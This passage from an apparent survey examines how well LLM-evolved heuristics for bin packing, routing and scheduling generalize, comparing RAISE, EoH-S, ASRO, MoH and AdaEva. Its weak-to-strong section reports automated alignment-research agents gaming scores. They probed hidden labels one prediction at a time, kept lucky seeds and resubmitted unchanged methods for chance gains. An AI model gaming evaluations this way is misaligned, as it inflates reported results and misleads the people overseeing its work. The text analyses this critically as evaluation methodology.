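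Choosing the winner on the search data instead of the reserved selection data made little difference, and test performance kept improving. Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore attribute the earlier decline to noisy evaluation rather than memorization of the validation data. This fits the calculation for packing rules, in which the winner's score is less inflated when all candidates share the same errors. Giving each attempt its own data removes much of this protection. But the experiment introduced the fixed data split, hidden labels and external scoring together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

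*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) also examines why the gap often stays small when an agent queries the same validation set many times. Its title suggests compression as the reason. As with the two-threshold packing rules, the union bound can cover every method with a short enough description. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can describe at most $10^{50}$ methods, so with 10,000 validation examples the bound is about 0.08, provided the description fixes everything except the training data.

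### Weak-to-strong training

Weak-to-strong supervision means training a strong model on labels from a weaker one, to simulate people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Performance is measured as the share recovered of the gap between the weak model's score and the score the strong model would get with correct labels. If those scores are 60% and 80%, a strong model that reaches 75% with the weak labels has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

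Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents that searched for better methods. The task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer, using a weak model with 0.5 billion parameters and a strong one with 4 billion. Two researchers recovered 0.23 of the performance gap between the models after seven days of tuning earlier methods. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

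The 0.97 is a search score, even though the agents could not see the test set's labels. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in the full report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that this turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents trained models from many random seeds, kept the luckiest and built the next generation on it. Others worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

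The better evidence comes from applying two of the methods to other tasks. The researchers allowed new settings but no changes to the methods themselves.

| Test | Best method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preferences (used in the search) | 0.97 | not listed |
| Checking mathematical answers | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Checking computer code | 0.47 | worse than no improvement |

The second method relies on the strong model's first guesses, which are much less accurate for code than for mathematics. The best method scores 0.47 on code, half its score on chat but about twice the human-tuned baseline.

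A production-scale trial on Claude Sonnet 4 improved the held-out score by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic says the trial used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it used a different one, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the search. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore never have been tested at production scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that they extracted the large model's preferences too crudely, so one failed trial does not show that the tested method cannot work at that scale.

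Their experience also shows that new data from the same field can be too easy a test. In mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak model altogether. Such shortcuts still worked on the supposedly different test data for mathematics and code because those data had the same regularities.

### Several benchmarks and somewhat larger models

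Chen, Wen and Kirchner used a stronger design in an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as deception and flattery. For each behaviour, the search scored methods on three to five benchmarks and kept another hidden. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

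For all ten behaviours, the method with the best search score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the search used only one benchmark, the result did not generalize.

For the larger models, the researchers first chose among the leading methods by their scores on the hidden benchmark, so that benchmark was no longer fully independent. They therefore used a separate audit with simulated conversations as the final test, and the methods passed it in almost every case. The researchers also compared the methods with an untrained model, which is easier to beat than a well-tuned existing method. The factor of 4.7 is small compared with the factor of 10,000 for Lion.

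Noise in the scores also affected the agents' behaviour. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of these involved resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Averaging the scores of identical submissions, instead of keeping the highest, would remove the reward for resubmitting.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also searched directly on a large model, which avoids the jump in scale. Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released model. But the same kind of audit guided the search, so the 65% partly reflects selection for high audit scores.

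### Dividing a small test budget

When each test is a training run, the budget may allow only a dozen comparisons between a discovered method and the baseline. Suppose the true gain varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each training run adds random noise of 0.3 points. One comparison on each of 12 tasks estimates the average gain with a standard error of 0.31 points, while four comparisons on each of three tasks give a standard error of 0.59 points. Repeats reduce only the training noise, so new tasks are usually a better use of the budget unless that noise is very large.

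Some tasks should change the dataset, others the type of model, and a few the scale. The baseline needs as much tuning as the new method on every task. For scale, the trend matters more than any single result. If a method gains 2 points on the proxy task, 1.5 at 10 times the size and 1 at 100 times, the gain is falling by half a point with each tenfold increase and would reach zero at 10,000 times if the trend continued.

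Screening on a series of small tasks can also rule out a method that needs scale to work. Wen and colleagues found that ideas involving reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small models, but they think these ideas might succeed on more capable ones. Testing a few promising rejected methods on a larger task would show how often this happens.

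## Building generalization into the search

Changing the search might produce heuristics that generalize better, whereas testing on new instances can only reject overfitted ones. Researchers have varied the instances used for scoring, generated instances that are hard for the current best heuristic, evolved sets of heuristics, trained across several tasks, and made programs simpler or less dependent on scale.

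These changes add little to the cost of language model calls but can require much more evaluation. *RAISE*, a June 2026 study that compares several of them, estimates the cost of packing searches that each generate 1,000 candidates. EoH is the unmodified search from *Evolution of Heuristics*.

| Search | Change | Lists packed | Language model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EoH | none (five fixed lists) | 5,000 | $1.78 |
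| MoH | training on two tasks | 10,000 | $1.95 |
| RAISE | hard lists added during the search | 17,880 | $1.79 |
| EoH-S | 128 varied lists and a set of rules | 128,000 | $1.81 |

### More varied scoring instances

The most direct remedy is to score candidates on instances that differ more from one another. In *EoH-S*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran three existing searches on 128 Weibull lists of 200 to 2,000 items at capacity 100. FunSearch and EoH had originally used five lists of 5,000 items. The table gives the excess for the originally published rules and the new ones.

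| Rule | 200 to 500 items, capacity 100 | 1,000 items, capacity 200 | 10,000 items, capacity 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fit | 6.27% | 2.20% | 1.54% |
| FunSearch, published | 25.10% | 8.27% | 1.20% |
| FunSearch, varied lists | 6.23% | 2.13% | 1.52% |
| EoH, published | 12.16% | 1.90% | 0.41% |
| EoH, varied lists | 6.19% | 2.40% | 1.70% |
| ReEvo, published | 8.77% | 1.20% | 0.68% |
| ReEvo, varied lists | 6.04% | 2.17% | 1.55% |

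The new rules perform almost exactly like best-fit. They avoid the published rules' heavy losses on short lists but also give up the gains on long ones. The reruns used a different language model and budget, so the lists may not be the only cause. Still, the result fits Hyde's expectation that best-fit is hard to beat on a mixture of lengths. If the user knows the list's length in advance, passing it to the priority function might remove this difficulty.

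### RAISE: hard lists near the training lists

A fixed collection of instances may not contain the ones that would expose a rule's weaknesses. RAISE looks for such instances while the search is running. Its formal goal is a max-min objective. With $S=\{x_1,\dots,x_5\}$ as the five training lists, it seeks

$$h^*=\arg\max_h\ \min_{x\in B_\varepsilon(S)} s(h,x),\qquad B_\varepsilon(S)=\{x : d(x,x_i)\le\varepsilon \text{ for some } i\}.$$

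This is the rule with the best worst-case score over all lists within distance $\varepsilon$ of a training list. The distance $d$ between two lists is the average absolute difference between the corresponding entries of the vectors that describe them. For bins of capacity 200, the vector probably gives the share of items of each size from 1 to 200. On that reading, two lists with no sizes in common are 0.01 apart. A radius $\varepsilon$ of 0.002 lets up to 20% of the items change size, and a radius of 0.01 allows any mix of sizes. Two random lists of 5,000 items from the same Weibull generator would be roughly 0.001 apart by chance.

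Every five generations, RAISE attacks its best rule with a small evolutionary search that uses no language model.

1. Describe. Each of eight candidates consists of 18 numbers. Nine of them set how much to add or subtract of nine basic shapes, such as mostly small items, mostly large items or two peaks. The other nine adjust the shapes and change the length of the list by up to 10%.
2. Pull back. If the resulting distribution is more than $\varepsilon$ away from the nearest training list, the program moves it straight back until the distance is exactly $\varepsilon$.
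3. Test. The program draws a list from this distribution and packs it with the best rule.
4. Select. It keeps the four candidates on which the rule did worst, then recombines and mutates them. The whole process runs for four rounds.

The worst list joins the scoring lists, and RAISE rescores its population of ten rules.

In practice, RAISE ranks rules by their average score on the scoring lists, not by the minimum in the formula. *RAISE* gives stability as the reason, because a single unusual list could otherwise decide the ranking, and the set of lists keeps changing. The two criteria can rank rules differently. Suppose one rule has an excess of 1% on four lists and 10% on a fifth, while another has 3% on all five. The first rule has the lower average excess, 2.8% against 3%, even though its worst case is much higher. A compromise would be to average over the worst fifth of the lists, much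 as Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues averaged over the worst 5% of workloads.

The adversary also searches for lists with a high excess, whether or not another rule could do better on them. If every item has size 101 and the capacity is 200, every rule needs one bin per item. The excess is 98%, but the list cannot separate good rules from bad ones. Subtracting best-fit's excess on the same list, as in differential testing, would avoid this.

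### The margin over best-fit

RAISE's test lists come from five distributions that differ from the Weibull distribution of its training lists. The table shows the excess for lists of 5,000 items at capacity 200, with five lists per distribution.

| Rule | Average | Uniform | Normal | Lognormal | Exponential | Triangular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EoH | 4.776% | 5.18% | 6.31% | 1.32% | 5.30% | 5.77% |
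| MoH | 3.856% | 5.28% | 6.53% | 0.92% | 1.44% | 5.11% |
| Best-fit | 1.948% | 1.72% | 2.80% | 1.91% | 0.30% | 3.01% |
| EoH-S, best single rule | 1.828% | 2.32% | 3.01% | 1.33% | 0.44% | 2.04% |
| RAISE, radius 0.001 | 2.859% | 3.81% | 4.23% | 0.82% | 3.44% | 2.00% |
| RAISE, radius 0.002 | 1.671% | 1.95% | 2.91% | 1.25% | 0.31% | 1.92% |
| RAISE, radius 0.005 | 2.021% | 2.79% | 3.40% | 1.01% | 0.27% | 2.64% |
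| RAISE, radius 0.010 | 1.930% | 1.67% | 2.76% | 2.06% | 0.35% | 2.80% |

The improvement over EoH is large, but the lead over best-fit is only 0.28 percentage points, about five bins on a list that needs 2,000. At radius 0.002, RAISE's rule beats best-fit on the lognormal and triangular lists and loses on the other three kinds. Across all twelve combinations of length and capacity, its excess averages 1.95%, against 2.10% for best-fit. Best-fit wins at three of the four capacities on 1,000-item lists, but RAISE wins at every capacity on longer lists.

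Even this small lead is probably overstated. *RAISE* reports all four radii on the test lists, describes no separate validation data, and presents the version with radius 0.002 as its main result. The average over the four radii is 2.12%, which is worse than best-fit. *RAISE* also reports only one result per radius, so the differences between radii may be ordinary variation between searches. Choosing the radius on two of the distributions and testing it on the other three would have made the result more convincing.

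The other two tasks, job scheduling and vehicle routing, used a radius of 0.002 throughout. RAISE had the best average in four of their five settings, by 0.1% to 0.9%, and came second in the fifth.

Removing parts of the system suggests that the hard lists matter more than the distance limit. The average excess across all sizes was 3.60% without the adversary, 2.01% with an adversary free of any limit, and 1.95% with the full system. A version that skipped only the pull-back step did far worse, at 5.96%. *RAISE* attributes this to lists too far from the training data, but the adversary without a limit could generate such lists too. This inconsistency is another reason to repeat the runs.

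### Opponents that the search remembers

An adversary can also be a program that generates difficult instances. In *ACEvo* (2025), a language model writes both these generators and the heuristics. If each side is trained only against its latest opponent, the search can cycle, producing a rule that handles a new kind of list but no longer handles an old one.

*Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by keeping every earlier opponent. Its system, ASRO, treats the search as an eight-round game between rules and generators.

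1. It tests every stored rule on every stored generator.
2. From these results, it computes the mixture of generators that is hardest for the rules, and the mixture of rules that copes best with the generators.
3. A language model search finds a new rule that does well against the mixture of generators. Another search finds a new generator that is hard for the mixture of rules. Both join the store.

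A small share of the instances always comes from an ordinary generator, so that the rules do not specialize in odd cases. The search for new rules works as in EoH, so a comparison of the two methods has unusually few confounders. Gaps are measured relative to the optimum, or to a lower bound where the optimum is unknown.

| Packing lists | Best-fit | EoH | ASRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, as in training | 1.75% | 1.56% | 1.20% |
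| Falkenauer T | 12.66% | 12.11% | 7.11% |
| Hard28, random order | 8.45% | 8.40% | 8.06% |
| Hard28, smallest items first | 40.02% | 40.02% | 12.45% |

The largest improvement comes from changing the order of the items. One of ASRO's generators produced lists that are easy to pack at first but leave the free space scattered over many bins. RAISE's adversary changes the mix of item sizes and the length of the list, so it cannot directly find weaknesses that depend on item order.

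Ke and colleagues also tested simpler alternatives on routing problems. A fixed mixture of city layouts and an adversary without memory each improved on EoH, but neither matched ASRO. ASRO needs more computation per round, though it still performed better when both methods had equal running time.

Adversarial testing during the search can also be too strict. When Zhou and colleagues rejected every program for which AIChilles found a losing input, most of the benchmark gains disappeared. In RAISE and ASRO, such inputs only affect the score.

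### A set of rules instead of one

EoH-S abandons the idea that one rule must suit every instance. It evolves a set $H$ of ten rules and scores the set by the best rule for each instance. If $f_i(h)$ is the excess of rule $h$ on list $i$, the search minimizes

$$F(H)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min_{h\in H} f_i(h).$$

Suppose rule A has an excess of 3% on each of two lists, rule B has 0% and 8%, and rule C has 8% and 0%. A search that ranks rules by their average puts A first, but B and C together score 0%. EoH-S starts with the best rule on average, A, then keeps adding whichever rule lowers $F$ most. Adding B brings the set's score to 1.5%, and adding C brings it to 0%. To create new rules, EoH-S often shows the language model the two existing rules whose results differ most across the lists.

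On Weibull lists of 5,000 items at capacity 200, the EoH-S set had an excess of 0.33%, compared with 1.61% for best-fit. Taking the best of ten results always lowers the excess, so Liu, Liu and colleagues gave the other methods the same advantage. The ten best rules from EoH, trained on the same 128 lists, still had an excess of 1.58%, so the rules in the EoH-S set do complement each other. But on four of five public packing collections, the set improved on the ten best rules from EoH or ReEvo by at most 0.2 percentage points. All 128 training lists were Weibull lists, so the search had little opportunity to evolve rules specialized for other kinds of list.

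These figures hold only if the user knows which rule is best for each list. For a delivery route, a computer can run all ten rules and keep the shortest trip. In online packing, each placement is final, so the user needs a selector. It could use the expected length of the list, the customer's previous orders, or a simulation of all ten rules on the items received so far. Liu, Liu and colleagues leave automatic selection to future work.

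A selector's mistakes can cancel much of the gain. If the right rule saves 1.2 percentage points and a wrong one loses 3, a selector that is right 80% of the time saves only $0.8\times1.2-0.2\times3=0.36$ points. A fair test must therefore include the selector. RAISE's comparison avoids the problem by using only the best single rule from the EoH-S set. That rule still did slightly better than best-fit on average, but using it alone loses the benefit of having a set.

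*MOSAIC* combines a set of rules with an adversary. It divides the instance space into a grid, keeps a specialist rule for each occupied cell, and evolves instances on which one rule does much better than another. Instances that are equally hard for both rules therefore don't help the search. On routing problems, freezing the instances raised the average gap from 9.57% to 10.24%, while replacing the grid with an ordinary population raised it to 13.12%, so keeping specialists mattered more than generating new instances. MOSAIC chooses its final set on held-out instances, but its results also use the best rule in the set for each test instance.

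### Training across tasks

In *Generalizable Heuristic Generation Through LLMs with Meta-Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) evolve the search procedure itself. Their system, MoH, works with optimizers, which are programs that determine which existing rules to show the language model, what to ask it for and which results to keep.

1. The current optimizer writes several new optimizers.
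2. Each new optimizer evolves a separate rule for every training task, such as routes through 20, 50, 100 and 200 cities.
3. MoH scores the optimizer by the results of its best rules, giving larger problems more weight.
4. The best optimizer writes the next generation.

For a new task, the user runs the finished optimizer again to get a new rule, so no single rule has to work on all the tasks.

Shi and colleagues report an average excess of 0.453% for online packing, compared with 0.680% for EoH and 1.607% for best-fit. These are the best of three runs on Weibull lists of 1,000 to 10,000 items. In routing, rules that guide a local search produced trips 1.48% longer than the optimum, compared with 2.66% for the best competing method. Both routing results are for maps of 1,000 cities, five times the largest training size.

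In RAISE's tests, MoH had an excess of 3.856%, about twice that of best-fit. The two results do not contradict each other, because RAISE ran one published MoH rule on five unfamiliar distributions without rerunning the optimizer. This is a fair test of that rule and a useful warning to anyone who wants to copy it from the paper, but it is weak evidence about MoH as a method. Shi and colleagues describe generalization across sizes as their main aim, and their procedure for a new task is to evolve a new rule. They did this for one change of distribution, from evenly spread to clustered cities, and got a gap of 0.268%, compared with 0.290% for ReEvo.

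The comparison is also poorly documented. According to the main text of *RAISE*, the experiment used the published MoH rule, and EoH-S used 128 lists. According to the appendix, all the language model methods trained on the same five lists. A fairer experiment would give every method a few lists from each new distribution and the same budget for adapting to it. RAISE would still have an advantage when no such lists are available.

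### Shorter and scale-free programs

There is little evidence that penalizing long programs helps, since none of the studies in this section compares the same search with and without a length penalty. The union bound is tighter for short programs, but a short program can still fit the wrong distribution. The three-line c14 came last on all 12 datasets of Sim and colleagues, while the 36-feature uncertainty formula of Seleznyov and colleagues transferred well.

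Program length is therefore best used to choose between programs with nearly equal scores. Among those within one standard error of the best score, a user can choose the shortest, which will at least be easier to check.

The evidence is better for removing constants that depend on the units. In RAISE's tests, item sizes grow in proportion to bin capacity, so a good scale-free rule should do about equally well at every capacity. The table averages the published figures over the three list lengths and five distributions.

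| Rule | Capacity 100 | Capacity 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fit | 2.05% | 2.13% |
| RAISE | 1.90% | 2.05% |
| EoH | 4.37% | 6.00% |
| ReEvo | 3.29% | 6.35% |
| MoH | 3.60% | 7.62% |

RAISE's rule relies mainly on ratios. It uses the share of the free space that the item would fill and the fraction that would remain. It also uses an estimate of how many more items would fit, assuming each is 60% as large as the current one. The reliance on ratios probably explains much of the rule's stability, although the adversary could have contributed too.

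The rule still contains one constant tied to the units, a penalty of 0.002 points for every unit of space left. This penalty is described in a code comment as a small tie-breaker. It is at most 0.4 points at capacity 200, but at capacity 20,000 it can reach 40 points and outweigh all the other terms. The rule then picks the bin with the least space left, as best-fit does. Absolute constants are usually risky, but this one happens to lead to a safe choice on very large bins.

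A search can rule out constants tied to one bin capacity by passing item sizes and free space to the function as fractions of that capacity. This has no drawbacks, but the thresholds may still be wrong for a different mix of items.

### Spending evaluations where they matter

Testing on varied instances takes a lot of computation, mainly because every candidate has to run on all of them. *AdaEva* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) reduces the computation by dropping weak candidates early. Its successive halving version removes a fixed share of the candidates at each stage and tests the rest on more instances. Its racing version starts with five instances, adds one at a time, and drops a candidate once a statistical test shows it is inferior.

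They compared these versions with four fixed strategies, using equal evaluation budgets, in 14 combinations of search method, problem and language model. The held-out instances differed from the scoring instances in size or source. The table averages the published ranks, which run from 1 (best) to 6 (worst).

| Instances per candidate | Bin packing (4 combinations) | Other problems (10 combinations) |
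|---|---|---|
| One | 2.90 | 5.05 |
| A quarter | 2.96 | 3.23 |
| Half | 3.65 | 3.35 |
| All | 4.61 | 4.65 |
| Successive halving | 3.22 | 2.58 |
| Racing | 3.66 | 2.14 |

Racing ranked first in 8 of the 14 combinations and second in two more. The standard practice of running every candidate on every instance had the worst average rank because it left time for the fewest candidates. The adaptive versions tested 2.5 to 10 times as many. However, ranks do not show how large the differences in quality were, and the budgets do not cover generating the extra candidates.

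Packing was the exception. All the scoring lists had 5,000 items and the same capacity, and an initial group of candidates ranked in the same order on every list. One list was therefore enough to compare them, so racing wasted effort by starting with five. Adding more lists of this kind would not have made the rules more general.

When the instances are varied, the first batch tested should include every important kind. Otherwise the search can discard good rules early, as it can when it screens them on small problems.

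### Which remedy for which target

| What the user knows | Change to the search | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One stable distribution | more lists from that distribution, with racing or halving if evaluation is slow | the distribution changes later |
| A known range of distributions | lists from the whole range, and a set of rules if no single rule does well | the selector picks the wrong rule |
| Little about future inputs | scale-free inputs and an adversary that keeps earlier hard instances | the rule becomes no better than best-fit |

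When the distribution is stable, extra variety can hurt, as the reruns on lists of many lengths suggest. The ab-rules are worth trying before any search. If the distribution changes occasionally and new samples are available each time, rerunning the search will probably work better than relying on one rule for every future case.

For a known range, it helps to evolve a single rule first and compare it with a specialist for each part. If the specialists are only slightly better, they are not worth building a selector for. If they are much better and the whole instance is available in advance, running all of them is safest.

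When future inputs are largely unknown, the adversary's limits should reflect what could plausibly happen, such as the smallest item a warehouse might ship. The user should choose settings like RAISE's radius on some distributions and test the result on others, running several searches per setting. If the average lead over best-fit is no larger than the variation between searches, best-fit is the better choice.
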